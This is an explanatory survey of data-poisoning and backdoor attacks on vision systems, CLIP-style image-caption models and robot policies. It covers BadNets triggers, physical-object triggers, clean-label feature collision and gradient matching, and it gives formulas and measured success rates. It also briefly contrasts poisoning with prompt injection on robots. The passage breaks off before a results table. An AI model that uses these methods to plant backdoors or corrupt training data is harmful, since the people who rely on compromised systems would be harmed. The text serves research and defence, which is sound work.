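# Poisoned training data in vision systems and robots, and how seriously researchers take the threat

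## What data poisoning is and what an attacker must control

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine-learning system's training data so that the trained system misbehaves in a way the attacker wants. The attacker adds examples to the data or alters existing ones. Usually someone else then trains a model on that data and deploys it. The idea is older than modern image recognition. Researchers tried it on spam filters in 2004, and have since applied it to handwritten digits, photographs, road signs and robots that learn from recorded demonstrations. How dangerous it is in practice depends a great deal on what the attacker must control.

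### How a model learns from examples

An image classifier learns from pairs, each an image and a label that names its class. To a computer, a small colour photograph of a stop sign is a grid of a few thousand numbers. The classifier is a function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, and it turns that grid into a score for every possible label. At the start of training the scores are close to random. The training program runs a batch of images through the model, computes a loss (a number that grows as the scores depart from the given labels), and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this many thousands of times. With D for the training data, θ for the parameters and L for the loss, training looks for

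θ* = the θ that minimises L(D, θ).

The loss in that expression compares the model's output with the labels supplied with the images, not with the real signs, so anyone who supplies images and labels has some influence over θ*. Suppose a few hundred pictures of stop signs with a yellow sticker are labeled "speed limit". A model can lower its loss on those pictures by treating the sticker as evidence for "speed limit", and ordinary training will tend to find parameters that do this.

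A robot policy, the learned function that turns a robot's observations into actions, can learn in much the same way from richer examples. Each example, called a demonstration or episode, is a recording of one run of a task, often with a person steering the arm. It contains the camera images, a written instruction such as "put the cup in the sink", and the action at each moment, stored as a handful of numbers for the movement of the hand and the gripper. Policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions are called vision-language-action models, or VLAs. Training reduces the gap between the action the policy predicts and the recorded action, which serves the same purpose as a classifier's label. Unlike a classifier's mistake, which affects only one image, a wrong movement changes what the robot's camera sees next, and the policy has to continue from there.

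### Neighbouring problems

Poisoning affects a model through its training, whereas the better-known adversarial example is an input that someone alters after training to make an unpoisoned model get it wrong. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of attacks on machine learning, describes an adversarial example against the vision system of iCub, a humanoid robot whose classifier distinguished 28 household objects. Adding faint computed noise to a picture made the system mistake a laundry detergent for a cup, without changing the training data or the model's parameters.

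Prompt injection also works on a finished model. The attacker places text where the model will take it in, and the model follows it as if it were a legitimate instruction. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes, lists prompt injection separately from data poisoning. If a robot obeys a sentence on a card in front of its camera and nobody tampered with its training, that is prompt injection. A poisoned robot that had learned to react to the same card could behave the same way, and an investigator would have to examine the training data to tell the two apart.

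Large datasets also contain many honest mistakes. These differ from poison in effect as well as intent, because accidental errors tend to scatter while an attacker can choose the most damaging error available. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, measured this difference on a support vector machine, an older type of classifier that separates two classes by the widest margin it can find. They trained it on 100 images of two handwritten digits, such as 7s and 1s, then added one digit with the wrong label, a mistake an annotator could make by accident. They then changed the added image's pixels step by step in whatever direction raised the classifier's error. In the runs they show, the error rose from between 2 and 5% without the extra image to between 15 and 20% with it, well above what the wrong label caused by itself. The training set was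 tiny, the results varied a lot from run to run, and the attacker knew the training data, which they call generally unrealistic.

### Three goals

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, sorts poisoning attacks by the attacker's goal.

The crudest aim is general degradation, which the literature calls indiscriminate or availability poisoning: the model should get worse at everything, until its owner can no longer use it. Written out, the attacker's problem has the trainer's problem inside it. The attacker picks poisoned examples P to

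maximise L(V, θ*), where θ* is the θ that minimises L(D ∪ P, θ),

and V is a set of clean images on which the attacker wants the model to fail. Every change to P changes θ*, so an attacker who solves this directly has to work out again and again what the victim's training would produce. That was feasible for support vector machines. For large modern networks it is expensive, as *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022) points out. A model that fails at everything also draws attention to itself.

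An attacker may instead want the model to make an error on one chosen input, such as a particular photograph of someone, without changing its behaviour on other inputs. Papers call this targeted poisoning. The attacker must know the input in advance but needs no access to it while the system is running. Cinà and colleagues found this knowledge crucial for some attacks, although earlier papers had not stated the requirement explicitly. They do not expect an attack built for one image to work on another image of the same class.

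A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The trigger may be a mark, an object, a word or, for a robot, a state such as a certain position of the arm. The sticker on the stop sign is a trigger, and in principle it works on any sign, so the attacker does not need to know which one the car will meet. However, according to *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022), a backdoor requires access to the training data and also to the input at the time of use, where someone has to place the trigger.

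Researchers use the term "targeted" inconsistently. *Securing AI Systems* (2025), a guide to known attacks, counts backdoors as a special case of targeted poisoning. Biggio and Roli complain that some researchers call an attack "targeted" when it affects specific inputs, while others use the word for an attack that forces a specific wrong answer. A backdoor is usually targeted in the second sense, forcing a specific wrong answer whatever the input.

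### The threat model

A claim that poisoning works means very little without a threat model, which describes what the attacker wants, knows and can change.

Attackers differ in how much they know about the system they target. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the training data, the model's design and its parameters. Cinà and colleagues grant that this is often unrealistic, but it gives defenders a worst case to test against. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no direct view of any of these. The attacker usually collects similar data, trains a similar model as a surrogate, and crafts the poison against it, hoping the effect transfers to the target. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) places grey-box attacks in between, such as when an attacker has the pretrained model the victim starts from but not the data the victim will add. Biggio and Roli doubt that anyone ever attacks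 with zero knowledge. For example, someone who wants to fool an animal classifier already knows that it was trained on pictures of animals and that its inputs are pixels.

Papers differ widely in what they assume an attacker can do. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues started from a modest assumption, which they called the contamination assumption, that the attacker controls some of the victim's training data. They then restricted the attacker further, who could write any message body but not freely choose the header, and whose messages the victim always labeled as spam. For images, the equivalent questions are how many the attacker can insert, how visibly they may differ from ordinary ones, and who labels them. An attacker who assigns the labels can simply label a stop sign "speed limit". If a person checks every label, the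 attacker needs a clean-label attack, in which every poisoned example carries a label that the checker would accept.

There is a larger divide between data-only attacks and training-control attacks. In a data-only attack, the attacker can influence the model only through the training examples, and the victim chooses the model, trains it and keeps the result. In a training-control attack, the attacker also runs or alters the training process, or supplies the trained model. Cinà and colleagues describe when each can arise. A company that collects images from outside and trains its own model from scratch is open to data-only attacks. A company that sends its data to an outside firm and gets a model back is open to a training-control attack. BadNets, the 2017 work on marked road signs, considered this second case. Fine-tuning, in which the user downloads a pretrained model and trains it further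 on new data, is open to both kinds of attack, because the new data may be poisoned or the downloaded model may already be compromised.

A malicious trainer can rewrite the loss, decide how often the model sees each example, or edit the parameters directly. Someone who has only uploaded pictures can do none of this, so a high success rate for the trainer is poor evidence that the uploader would succeed. However, an outside trainer has to deliver a model the customer will accept. Cinà and colleagues regard degrading the model's overall performance as unworkable here, because the customer would check its accuracy and reject it. The one exception they know of is an attack called sponge poisoning, which makes the model slower instead of less accurate.

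### Three measures, and what a clean test misses

Researchers who test backdoors report three numbers. In an invented dataset of 50,000 photographs of road signs, an attacker has poisoned 500 by adding a yellow sticker to stop signs and labelling them "speed limit".

The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that are poisoned, here 500 out of 50,000, or 1%. Clean performance is how well the finished model does on ordinary inputs. For example, it might classify 94.8% of 10,000 unmarked test photographs correctly, compared with 95.0% for the same model trained without the poison. The attack success rate is the share of triggered or targeted trials in which the model does what the attacker wanted. If the tester puts the sticker on 1,000 new photographs of stop signs and the model outputs "speed limit" for 970 of them, the rate is 97%. A model trained without the poison would also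 get some stickered signs wrong in this way, so only the excess over its rate is due to the backdoor.

A low poisoning rate can understate how much data an attacker must add. Nelson and colleagues made a popular spam filter close to useless by adding 101 attack messages to a training set of 10,000, about 1%. But those messages contained whole dictionaries, and the researchers report that at a rate of 2%, the attack messages held more than six times as many words as all the legitimate training data together. Poisoning rates for robots can be similarly unclear, because one episode holds many camera frames and the share of episodes poisoned may differ from the share of frames. In their table of attacks on vision models, Cinà and colleagues class anything up to 10% of the training set as a small amount of poison. For a set of 50,000 images that would mean 5,000, and few outsiders could get that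 many past a careful owner.

The owner of the invented model sees 94.8% accuracy on the clean test and has no reason to worry. The test contains only ordinary photographs, on which the poisoned model behaves almost exactly like an unpoisoned one. The two models differ on signs with stickers, and the test has none. Adding more photographs of the same sort would not help much. If one road sign in a million happened to have such a sticker, a test of 10,000 signs would have about a 1% chance of including one, and the resulting mistake would lower the measured accuracy by 0.01 percentage points.

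Testing on data from the same source can be worse still. Suppose the owner sets aside a random fifth of the 50,000 images for testing. About 100 of the poisoned images end up in the test set with their false labels. When the model classifies a stickered stop sign as a speed limit sign, its answer matches the false label, so the owner's software marks it correct.

Ordinary testing also misses an error on one chosen photograph, unless that photograph is in the test set. It does catch general degradation, because that attack is meant to lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. With robots, the small number of real trials makes detection harder. A policy that succeeds in 19 of 20 trials may have a true success rate anywhere from about 75% to nearly 100%, so testing can miss even a sizable drop in performance on ordinary inputs.

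### From spam filters to deep networks

The first targets were spam filters, which learn from the mail that users mark as junk. Most of the well-known work of 2004 concerned evasion, or wording a message so that it slips past a filter already trained. But that year Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004), in *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*, added common English words to the spam from which a filter learned, and the filter began to treat those words as signs of spam. The share of blocked messages that really were spam fell from 85% to 67% in one configuration and from 94% to 84% in another. They saw no immediate danger, partly because the attack needed all the big spammers to cooperate. Biggio and Roli overlook this report when they date the earliest poisoning attacks to between 2006 and 2010. In 2006 the software author Graham-Cumming (2006) reviewed the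 evidence in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* and judged the threat real, "but either impractical or defeatable", while urging further research. The 2012 attack on support vector machines extended poisoning to images, though only of handwritten digits. By 2017 Biggio and Roli could cite first attempts on deep networks, including attacks in which someone plants a backdoor in a pretrained model and releases it for others to build on.

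## Backdoors planted with marked and relabelled images

The simplest backdoor attack on an image classifier is the one in the invented road-sign dataset, where stop signs with a sticker are labelled "speed limit". Ordinary training is enough to plant the backdoor, because the classifier lowers its loss by matching the labels it is given, including the wrong ones.

### Why one network can learn both tasks

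The average loss over a poisoned dataset splits into two parts. With p for the poisoning rate,

L(θ) = (1 − p) · L_clean(θ) + p · L_trig(θ)

where L_clean is the average loss on ordinary images with their true labels, and L_trig is the average loss on marked images with the attacker's label. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, write it as the sum of a "clean loss" and an "attack loss". The owner sees only the total and minimises it like any other.

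A model can answer "stop" to a plain stop sign and "speed limit" to one marked with a sticker without contradiction, because the two images are different inputs. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) imagine a system in which one network classifies the sign, another checks for the mark, and a final layer picks the answer. An attacker cannot add parts to a model whose design the customer has fixed, but an ordinary network usually has enough capacity to do both tasks. A few of its internal units need only respond to the mark by adding a large amount to the score for "speed limit". On unmarked images those units stay near zero, so the scores come out as before.

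When p is small, the second part of the loss is nearly negligible early in training, but it can dominate later. Suppose the model has learned to classify signs but does not yet respond to the sticker. It gives 99% probability to the true class of every image and, on a stickered stop sign, the remaining 1% to "speed limit". Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the supplied label, so the loss is about 0.01 for a clean image and 4.6 for a poisoned one. If 1% of the images are poisoned, clean images contribute about 0.010 to the total and poisoned images about 0.046, so the poisoned images account for about four fifths of the remaining loss. Learning to associate the sticker with "speed limit" is then the quickest way to lower the total.

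Accidental labelling mistakes can also account for most of the remaining loss, but scattered ones have little in common, so the model has to fit them more or less one by one. Poisoned images carry stickers that look alike, so they all push the parameters in a similar direction, and if no correctly labelled image carries the sticker, nothing counteracts them. This explains why a small share of poisoned images can be enough to plant a backdoor, but it doesn't give a minimum. The explanation fails when the model barely responds to the mark, or when similar marks appear on clean images.

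### BadNets

Gu and colleagues assumed an attacker who controls training, but they relied mainly on poisoned data. In some runs they also adjusted the training settings until the loss came down, which an attacker who could only alter the data could not have done.

The researchers began with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and a network that classified 99.5% of them correctly. The trigger was one bright pixel, or a small pattern of them, in the bottom right corner, which they had checked was dark in every ordinary image. For the single pixel, they tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. Error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network failed to give the attacker's chosen answer on at most 0.09% of marked digits. In a harder version, every marked digit was raised by one, so that a marked 3 became a 4, and the network had to detect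 the mark and still identify the digit. It got 0.56% of marked digits wrong by the attacker's labels, and its error on clean digits was 0.48%, slightly better than the unpoisoned network's 0.50%. The researchers found filters in the first layer that responded specifically to the mark.

The attack still worked with only 10% of the training images poisoned. As the share of poisoned images grew, the error on marked digits fell and the error on clean ones rose, as expected from the weights p and 1 − p.

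The traffic-sign experiments used 8,612 American road images and a detector that finds each sign and classifies it as stop, speed-limit or warning. The researchers pasted a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note, onto signs and labelled the marked stop signs as speed limits. The three resulting models classified 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for the unpoisoned model. With the bomb trigger, however, accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, which would have given an owner who checked each class separately some reason to look closer. The description of the sign experiments doesn't include a poisoning rate.

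In a small physical test, the researchers stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This was only one sign on one occasion, but it suggests that a model trained on images with pasted squares can react to a real note.

They then tested what happens when a user downloads a backdoored model for American signs and retrains it for Swedish ones. The user kept the early layers, which extract shapes and colours, and retrained only the last three on clean Swedish images. The new model classified 74.9% of clean signs correctly, slightly more than the 72.7% for a model retrained from one without the backdoor. On marked signs it got 61.6% right, compared with 70.2% for the model without the backdoor. The units that detect the trigger had therefore survived retraining, but they no longer produced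 the specific false answer because the new model has different classes. Instead, the mark moderately reduced accuracy.

The paper's abstract reports a larger drop, 25% on average, from a version in which the attacker found the trigger-detecting units in the American model and multiplied their input weights by 20 before releasing it. Accuracy then fell to 45.1% on marked Swedish signs and 68.3% on clean ones. Only someone who controls the model file can do this, so the smaller drop is the relevant evidence about poisoned data.

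### When the trigger is a real object

A mark pasted into a digital image reaches the model exactly as the attacker drew it. A real sticker looks smaller from a distance, narrower from the side and different in colour at dusk, and the camera may blur it. The attacker often can't choose where in the picture it will appear either. Each of these changes makes the input less like the marked images in the training set, and the second part of the loss covers only what those images contain.

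Wenger and colleagues tested whether everyday objects could trigger a backdoor in face recognition systems. They photographed ten volunteers, indoors and outdoors, with and without seven objects: dot stickers, sunglasses, two kinds of temporary tattoo, white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. The attacker could add photographs labelled with the wrong person's name but had no other influence on training. When 25% of the training photographs were poisoned, three networks misidentified the wearer in 81 to 100% of trials with six of the seven objects. Blurring and compressing the test photographs mostly failed to stop the attack, especially with the larger objects.

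Earrings were much less effective, succeeding 58 to 85% of the time, and they also lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs. The researchers suspected that face recognition models rely mostly on the middle of the face and little on its edges. They tested this by digitally moving the objects. Earrings succeeded 99% of the time when placed on the face and 69% when placed off it, while sunglasses fell from 99% to 81% when moved off the face. Earrings are a case where the model hardly detects the mark, and adding more poison helped only slowly.

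Two further experiments reduced what the attacker needs. In one, the attacker supplied photographs of only 10 of the 75 people in the dataset and poisoned a quarter of those. Sunglasses, the bandana and both tattoos still succeeded at least 97% of the time, though dot stickers fell to 85% and tape to 68%. In the other, the researchers digitally pasted sunglasses and bandanas onto training photographs. Real ones then activated the backdoor about as well as pasted ones, so an attacker would not need to stage hundreds of photographs. However, the main experiments needed 15 to 25% poisoned data, and they used a small dataset of ten people and models already trained on other face data.

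### Detectors and driving

A self-driving car has to locate objects as well as classify them, so it uses an object detector, which draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a class and a confidence score. An attacker may want the detector to misclassify a marked object or miss it. Both backdoors are harder to plant than one that mislabels a whole image, because the trigger can appear anywhere in the image and at any size.

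In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) measured how much a trigger's position and size matter. They trained a detector on images with a patch always in the top left corner, then tested the patch at 144 positions across the picture. The attack succeeded about 4% of the time on average across these positions, for every patch size from 10 to 40 pixels in images 640 pixels wide. It did better close to the trained corner, and a 50-pixel patch averaged 51%. Changing the trigger's size also weakened the attack, with one version working 87% of the time at the size used in training and noticeably less often at others. To address this, they photographed a real mug from several angles and pasted it into training images at many sizes and positions, and they report that the backdoor then works across the picture. The earlier *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023) also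 scaled the trigger with the object, but it changed the training procedure too, to make the backdoor more robust to physical noise.

Part of the success reported for earlier attacks of this kind came from how researchers measured it. A detector can draw two boxes around one sign, one with the attacker's class and one with the true class, and the usual attack success rate counts this as a success. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) therefore also measured how often the detector still reported the true class. In *BadDet+*, they compared BadDet, a 2022 attack that only changes the training data, with their own attack, which adds a penalty to the training loss whenever the model confidently assigns a marked object its true class. They trained four detectors on road images with a blue square pasted in as the trigger, then tested them on photographs of real signs with a physical blue square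 on them.

| Detector | Data-only: attacker's class found | Data-only: true class still found | Altered loss: attacker's class found | Altered loss: true class still found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 80% | 81% | 85% | 44% |
| Faster R-CNN | 94% | 99% | 90% | 27% |
| DINO | 80% | 22% | 82% | 19% |
| YOLOv5 | 82% | 22% | 68% | 31% |

On Faster R-CNN, the type of detector that Gu and colleagues had used, the data-only attack scored very well on the usual measure, but the detector almost always still reported the correct class alongside the false one. A car's software would receive both labels, and the effect would depend on how it resolved the conflict. On DINO and YOLOv5, the same attack mostly replaced the true class, and on YOLOv5 it worked better than the version that requires the attacker to control training.

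Making signs disappear was less reliable. The data-only method that deletes marked objects' boxes from the training annotations hid 70% of the real marked signs from DINO, 36% from YOLOv5, 15% from FCOS and under 1% from Faster R-CNN. The method with the altered loss hid 60% to 85%, down from 93% to 98% on digitally marked test images. Dunnett and colleagues also tried raising the poisoning rate of the data-only attacks, but for disappearance this helped little unless it seriously damaged performance on clean images. They conclude that poisoned data alone is an unreliable way to plant strong backdoors in detectors. I think that conclusion is too broad for misclassification, since two of their four detectors were vulnerable to it.

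The other evidence on driving is thinner. *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2022) uses two traffic cones in a particular arrangement as a trigger that makes the model misread the lane. Cones look harmless to anyone checking the data, and the researchers found no such arrangement in common driving datasets, so ordinary images would not counteract the false label during training. *FIGhost* (2025) objects that earlier physical triggers affect every vehicle with the backdoored model and have to be removed afterwards, and it proposes fluorescent ink on the sign instead. Test data is scarce too. For *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World*, Ma, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025) had to build their own collection of about 11,800 images, with T-shirts and hats as triggers, because no suitable one existed. *CIS-BA*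 (2025) still describes research on detector backdoors as being at an early stage.

### Models trained on images and captions

Many vision models now learn from pictures and their accompanying text, without a fixed list of classes. The best-known design, CLIP, has two networks, f for images and g for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. For an image a with caption b, training raises the inner product ⟨f(a), g(b)⟩, a measure of similarity, and lowers it for images and captions that don't belong together. To classify a photograph, the user writes a caption for each possible class, such as "a photo of a basketball", and picks the one whose embedding is closest to the photograph's. This is called zero-shot classification because the model needs no further training for the new classes.

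When a model learns from captioned images, the caption serves as the label, and usually nobody checks it. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, applied the older attacks to this kind of training. For a targeted attack, they paired one chosen image with captions about a false class. To plant a backdoor, they put a small checkered patch on many different images and paired those with the same kind of captions.

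The attacker has less direct control than with an ordinary classifier. Training can fit a false image-caption pair by moving the image's embedding towards the caption's, which the attacker wants, or by moving the caption's embedding towards the image's, which would leave the image classified as before. Carlini and Terzis used varied captions to encourage the first outcome, because training can move one image's embedding more easily than the embeddings of many different sentences.

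In one study, researchers trained a model on 3 million captioned pictures from the web. Three poisoned image-caption pairs, or 0.0001% of the data, made the model give one chosen image a chosen false class in 40% of attempts. In a dataset of 15 million, 15 poisoned pairs succeeded 20% of the time. The backdoor needed more poisoned pairs because it has to work on images the attacker has never seen. With 300 pairs, or 0.01%, the model gave about half the marked images the attacker's class. None of the poisoned models was significantly less accurate on ordinary images. The researchers wrote that earlier attacks with correctly labelled images needed to poison about 1% of the training data.

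A success rate of half is much lower than those reported for BadNets, and in these tests the patch sat in the same corner during training and use. But only 0.01% of the data was poisoned, compared with 10% in the digit experiments. Carlini and Terzis also found that the number of poisoned pairs mattered more than their share. To save computing time, they tested this by measuring how similar the embeddings of two marked images became, not the success rate. With 300 poisoned pairs, the effect stayed about the same whether the dataset held 50,000 pairs or 3 million, but with 75 it weakened once the dataset passed a million. Adding clean data may therefore dilute the poison without disabling it, at least within that range.

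Larger models were easier to backdoor. A model with 1 million parameters never learned the trigger, one with 5 million learned it in some runs, and one with 30 million learned it every time. With 75 poisoned pairs, the model learned a patch fixed in one corner but not one placed at random. Above about 300 pairs, random placement worked better, and the patch then took effect anywhere in the image. A trigger that must work in different positions therefore seems to require more poisoned examples, which fits the trouble Liu and colleagues had with fixed patches.

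The backdoor's behavior is less clear after a user adapts such a model. Some users keep f unchanged and train a simple classifier on its embeddings. Carlini and Terzis found that the backdoor could fail in this setup even when it worked in zero-shot classification, and they left the reason as an open question.

Later researchers have extended the attack to text. In *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025), the trigger is a piece of text, and any search query that contains it should bring up images from a class the attacker chose. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025), however, describes images as generally more practical to poison than text in web-scale datasets. The attack also looks difficult to spot during training. According to *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2023), a model learns the trigger and the ordinary content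 of the poisoned examples together. Its loss on them tends to fall about as fast as on clean data, so checking for examples that the model learns unusually quickly would reveal little.

*Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (2025) points out that some of the newer attacks on CLIP require the attacker to control training. In *BadCLIP++* (2026), for example, the attacker runs the whole training process and publishes the model for download.

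## Poisoned images that carry correct labels

In a clean-label attack, the attacker slightly changes the pixels of a training picture, such as a photograph of a dog, so that it corrupts the model even though it is correctly labelled "dog". Comparing the picture with its label reveals no mistake, whereas a stop sign labelled "speed limit" is easy to catch. The attacker also doesn't need to choose the label, which in many projects is impossible because the owner collects unlabelled pictures and pays people to label them. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) point out in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* that an attacker could leave such pictures on the web and wait for a data-collecting program to pick them up.

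Researchers usually cap the changes with a number, ε. Each pixel holds colour values from 0 to 255, and ε = 8 means the attacker can change each value by at most 8. People are bad at spotting such changes. In a test cited by Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) in *SAGE*, 48 professional annotators inspected images from 16 attacks and missed over 86% of the poisons that had altered pixels and correct labels. The test comes from *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022), which concludes that neither human inspection nor the automated methods of the time could pick out clean data precisely enough for effective defences.

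### A problem inside a problem

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, give the example of a system that classifies luggage images. An attacker wants it to classify one particular bag as safe, and can alter a small part of the training data. In symbols, the attacker chooses the changes δ to

minimise ℓ(x_t, y_adv; θ(δ)),

where θ(δ) is the θ that minimises (1/N) Σ ℓ(x_i + δ_i, y_i; θ).

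Here x_t is the target image, which shows the bag, and y_adv is the label the attacker wants for it. The loss of a model with parameters θ on an image x with label y is ℓ(x, y; θ). The N training images are x_1 to x_N, with correct labels y_1 to y_N, and δ_i is the change to the pixels of image i. This change is zero for all but a few images and never exceeds ε. As with general degradation, the attacker's problem contains the victim's ordinary training, which appears here in the second line.

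To improve δ step by step, the attacker needs to know how a small change to one pixel would alter the loss on the target. But that pixel affects the target only through θ(δ), the result of many thousands of updates, each building on the last. An exact calculation would have to trace the effect back through the entire training run, again after every change to δ. The victim's training also starts from random parameters and takes the images in random order, so a δ that is perfect for one run might fail in the next.

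An earlier attack called MetaPoison shortened the calculation by tracing only a couple of updates, but it had to average over many partly trained models. Geiping and colleagues estimate that the attack requires computation equivalent to 8,893 passes through the training data, compared with perhaps 200 for an ordinary training run. For ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, they estimate it would take more than 500 days on one graphics processor.

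### Feature collision

Shafahi and colleagues avoided the nested problem by attacking a victim who fine-tunes a downloaded network by training only its last layer. The fixed part, f, turns a picture into a list of numbers called its features, and the last layer draws a boundary between the classes in the space of these features. Since f doesn't change, an attacker with the same public network can compute any picture's features in advance.

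Suppose the attacker wants the model to call a particular photograph of a fish, t, a dog. The attacker starts from a photograph of a dog, b, and searches for the picture x that minimises

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖².

The first term is small when x has nearly the same features as the fish, and the second is small when x still looks like the original dog. β sets the balance between them. A labeller sees a dog and writes "dog", but the picture is next to the fish in feature space. To classify the picture correctly, the last layer has to shift its boundary to put it on the dog side, and the fish usually ends up there too.

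In the main experiment, the researchers trained a model's last layer on 900 images of dogs and 900 of fish. They took each of 1,099 test photographs in turn as the target, added one poisoned image made for it, and retrained the layer. The model misclassified the target every time, with a median confidence of 99.6%, while its overall accuracy, initially 99.5%, fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points. But the setup favoured the attacker because the last layer had more adjustable weights than there were training images, so it could fit all of them, including the poison. The researchers say that 100% success is not generally possible.

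A single poison failed when the victim retrained every layer. Retraining also changes f and corrects the flaw that had placed the dog next to the fish, so the poison moves back among the dogs while the target stays where it was. Shafahi and colleagues then made 50 poisons from different base images and blended the target into each at up to 30% opacity. The network could no longer separate so many varied images from the target, and the attack succeeded about 60% of the time when the aim was to make the network classify a bird as a dog. The network in this test was small and only 74.5% accurate without any poison.

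Networks also differ in their features, so a poison that closely matches the target in one network may not match it in another. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) addresses this with a method called convex polytope, which surrounds the target with several poisons. The last layer separates classes with a straight boundary, so if all the poisons fall on the dog side, anything between them does too. A later version, bullseye polytope, places the target near the centre of the group to leave more room for error.

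### Gradient matching

Geiping and colleagues wanted an attack that would work on a network trained from scratch, where the attacker has no fixed features to aim at. Each training update moves the network's parameters roughly opposite to the gradient of the loss, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. If the attacker could add the target image to the data with a false label, training on it would push the model toward the false answer. A clean-label attacker can't do that, so the method alters other images until their gradients add up to much the same direction as the gradient of the falsely labeled target.

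Let g_t be the gradient of ℓ(x_t, y_adv; θ), and g_P the sum of the gradients of the poisoned images with their correct labels. The attacker adjusts the pixels to minimise

1 − ⟨g_t, g_P⟩ / (‖g_t‖ ‖g_P‖).

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so the whole expression is zero when they point the same way. The attacker calculates it on one clean, already trained model and keeps that model's parameters fixed, so the calculation involves no training runs. When the victim later trains on the poisoned images, the updates that lower the loss on those images also lower the loss on the target with its false label.

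The researchers prove that the attack works if the gradients stay aligned during training and the updates are small enough. But the attacker can enforce the alignment for only one set of parameters, and the victim's model passes through many others during training. In a run they measured, the alignment stayed positive throughout on poisoned data, while on clean data it soon turned negative. This is encouraging for the attacker, but weaker than what the proof assumes.

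They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They altered 500 of them with ε = 16, chose ten targets at random, and trained eight new models for each target, using a common design called ResNet-18. The models gave the target the attacker's label 90% of the time. The feature-collision formula, used in the same procedure, succeeded about 1% of the time, and MetaPoison succeeded 43% of the time. On ImageNet, altering 0.05% of the images with ε = 8 produced 80% success, and the calculation took less than four hours on one processor.

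Most developers randomly crop and flip their training images, a practice called data augmentation, which can weaken the attack. In one test, gradient matching succeeded every time against a victim who didn't use augmentation and 33% of the time against one who did. When the attacker applied similar crops and flips while computing the poisons, the success rate rose to 91%. Against Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service whose models the researchers couldn't inspect, the attacker's label was the top prediction in only one run out of five, even with a large ε of 32.

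### Testing the attacks under the same conditions

The researchers in each of these papers chose the conditions under which they tested their attack. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2021, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues measured how much the results depended on those choices. They re-created the original tests of feature collision, convex polytope and two clean-label backdoor attacks. One, called the clean-label backdoor, distorts images to make their real content harder to recognise and adds a small patch, which encourages the model to rely on the patch. The other, the hidden-trigger backdoor, uses feature collision to give ordinary-looking images the features of a patched one. The researchers then changed one condition at a time, using random targets and usually 100 trials per figure.

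| Condition changed | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original setup) | 92% | 88% | 86% | 69% |
| Standard training recipe | 51% | 12% | 1% | 11% |
| Victim uses ResNet-18 | 4% | 88% | 80% | 18% |
| Pixel changes capped at ε = 8 | 7% | 80% | 10% | 59% |
| Network pretrained on different data | 16% | 100% | 2% | 25% |
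| Victim's design differs from attacker's | 4% | 16% | 86% | 2% |
| Target image mirrored | 7% | 40% | not tested | not tested |

The standard recipe combines data augmentation with the optimiser that most developers of image models use. (The figure for convex polytope here is 19% in the paper's main text but 12% in the appendix.) Two of the figures stay at the original level because nothing changed. Convex polytope's original victim was already a ResNet-18, and the clean-label backdoor's original victim already differed in design from the attacker's model.

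Mirroring the target changes its image less than outdoor conditions do. A car driving past a camera won't reproduce the exact photograph the attacker worked from, so a method that fails on a mirror image is unlikely to hide the car. Some of the poisoned images were also visibly altered. The original version of feature collision has no hard limit on pixel changes, and Schwarzschild and colleagues show a cat that it made unrecognisable.

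They also found that the effect of a given poisoning rate depends on the size of the dataset. When they kept the rate at 1% and enlarged the training set from 500 images to 50,000, convex polytope's success rate fell from 100% to 26%, while the clean-label backdoor's rose from 6% to 92%. Even a 1% rate can be hard to reach for an attacker who alters images of only one class. In a dataset with 1,000 classes, someone who controlled a tenth of one class would control 0.01% of the whole dataset.

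To allow fair comparisons, the researchers built a benchmark in which every attack faces the same randomly drawn targets and base images, the same pretrained networks, ε = 8, and a patch of 5 by 5 pixels for backdoors. When the victim trains only the last layer, the attacker may alter 25 of 2,500 images. When the victim trains from scratch, the limit is 500 of 50,000. They added bullseye polytope and gradient matching, and obtained these success rates on CIFAR-10:

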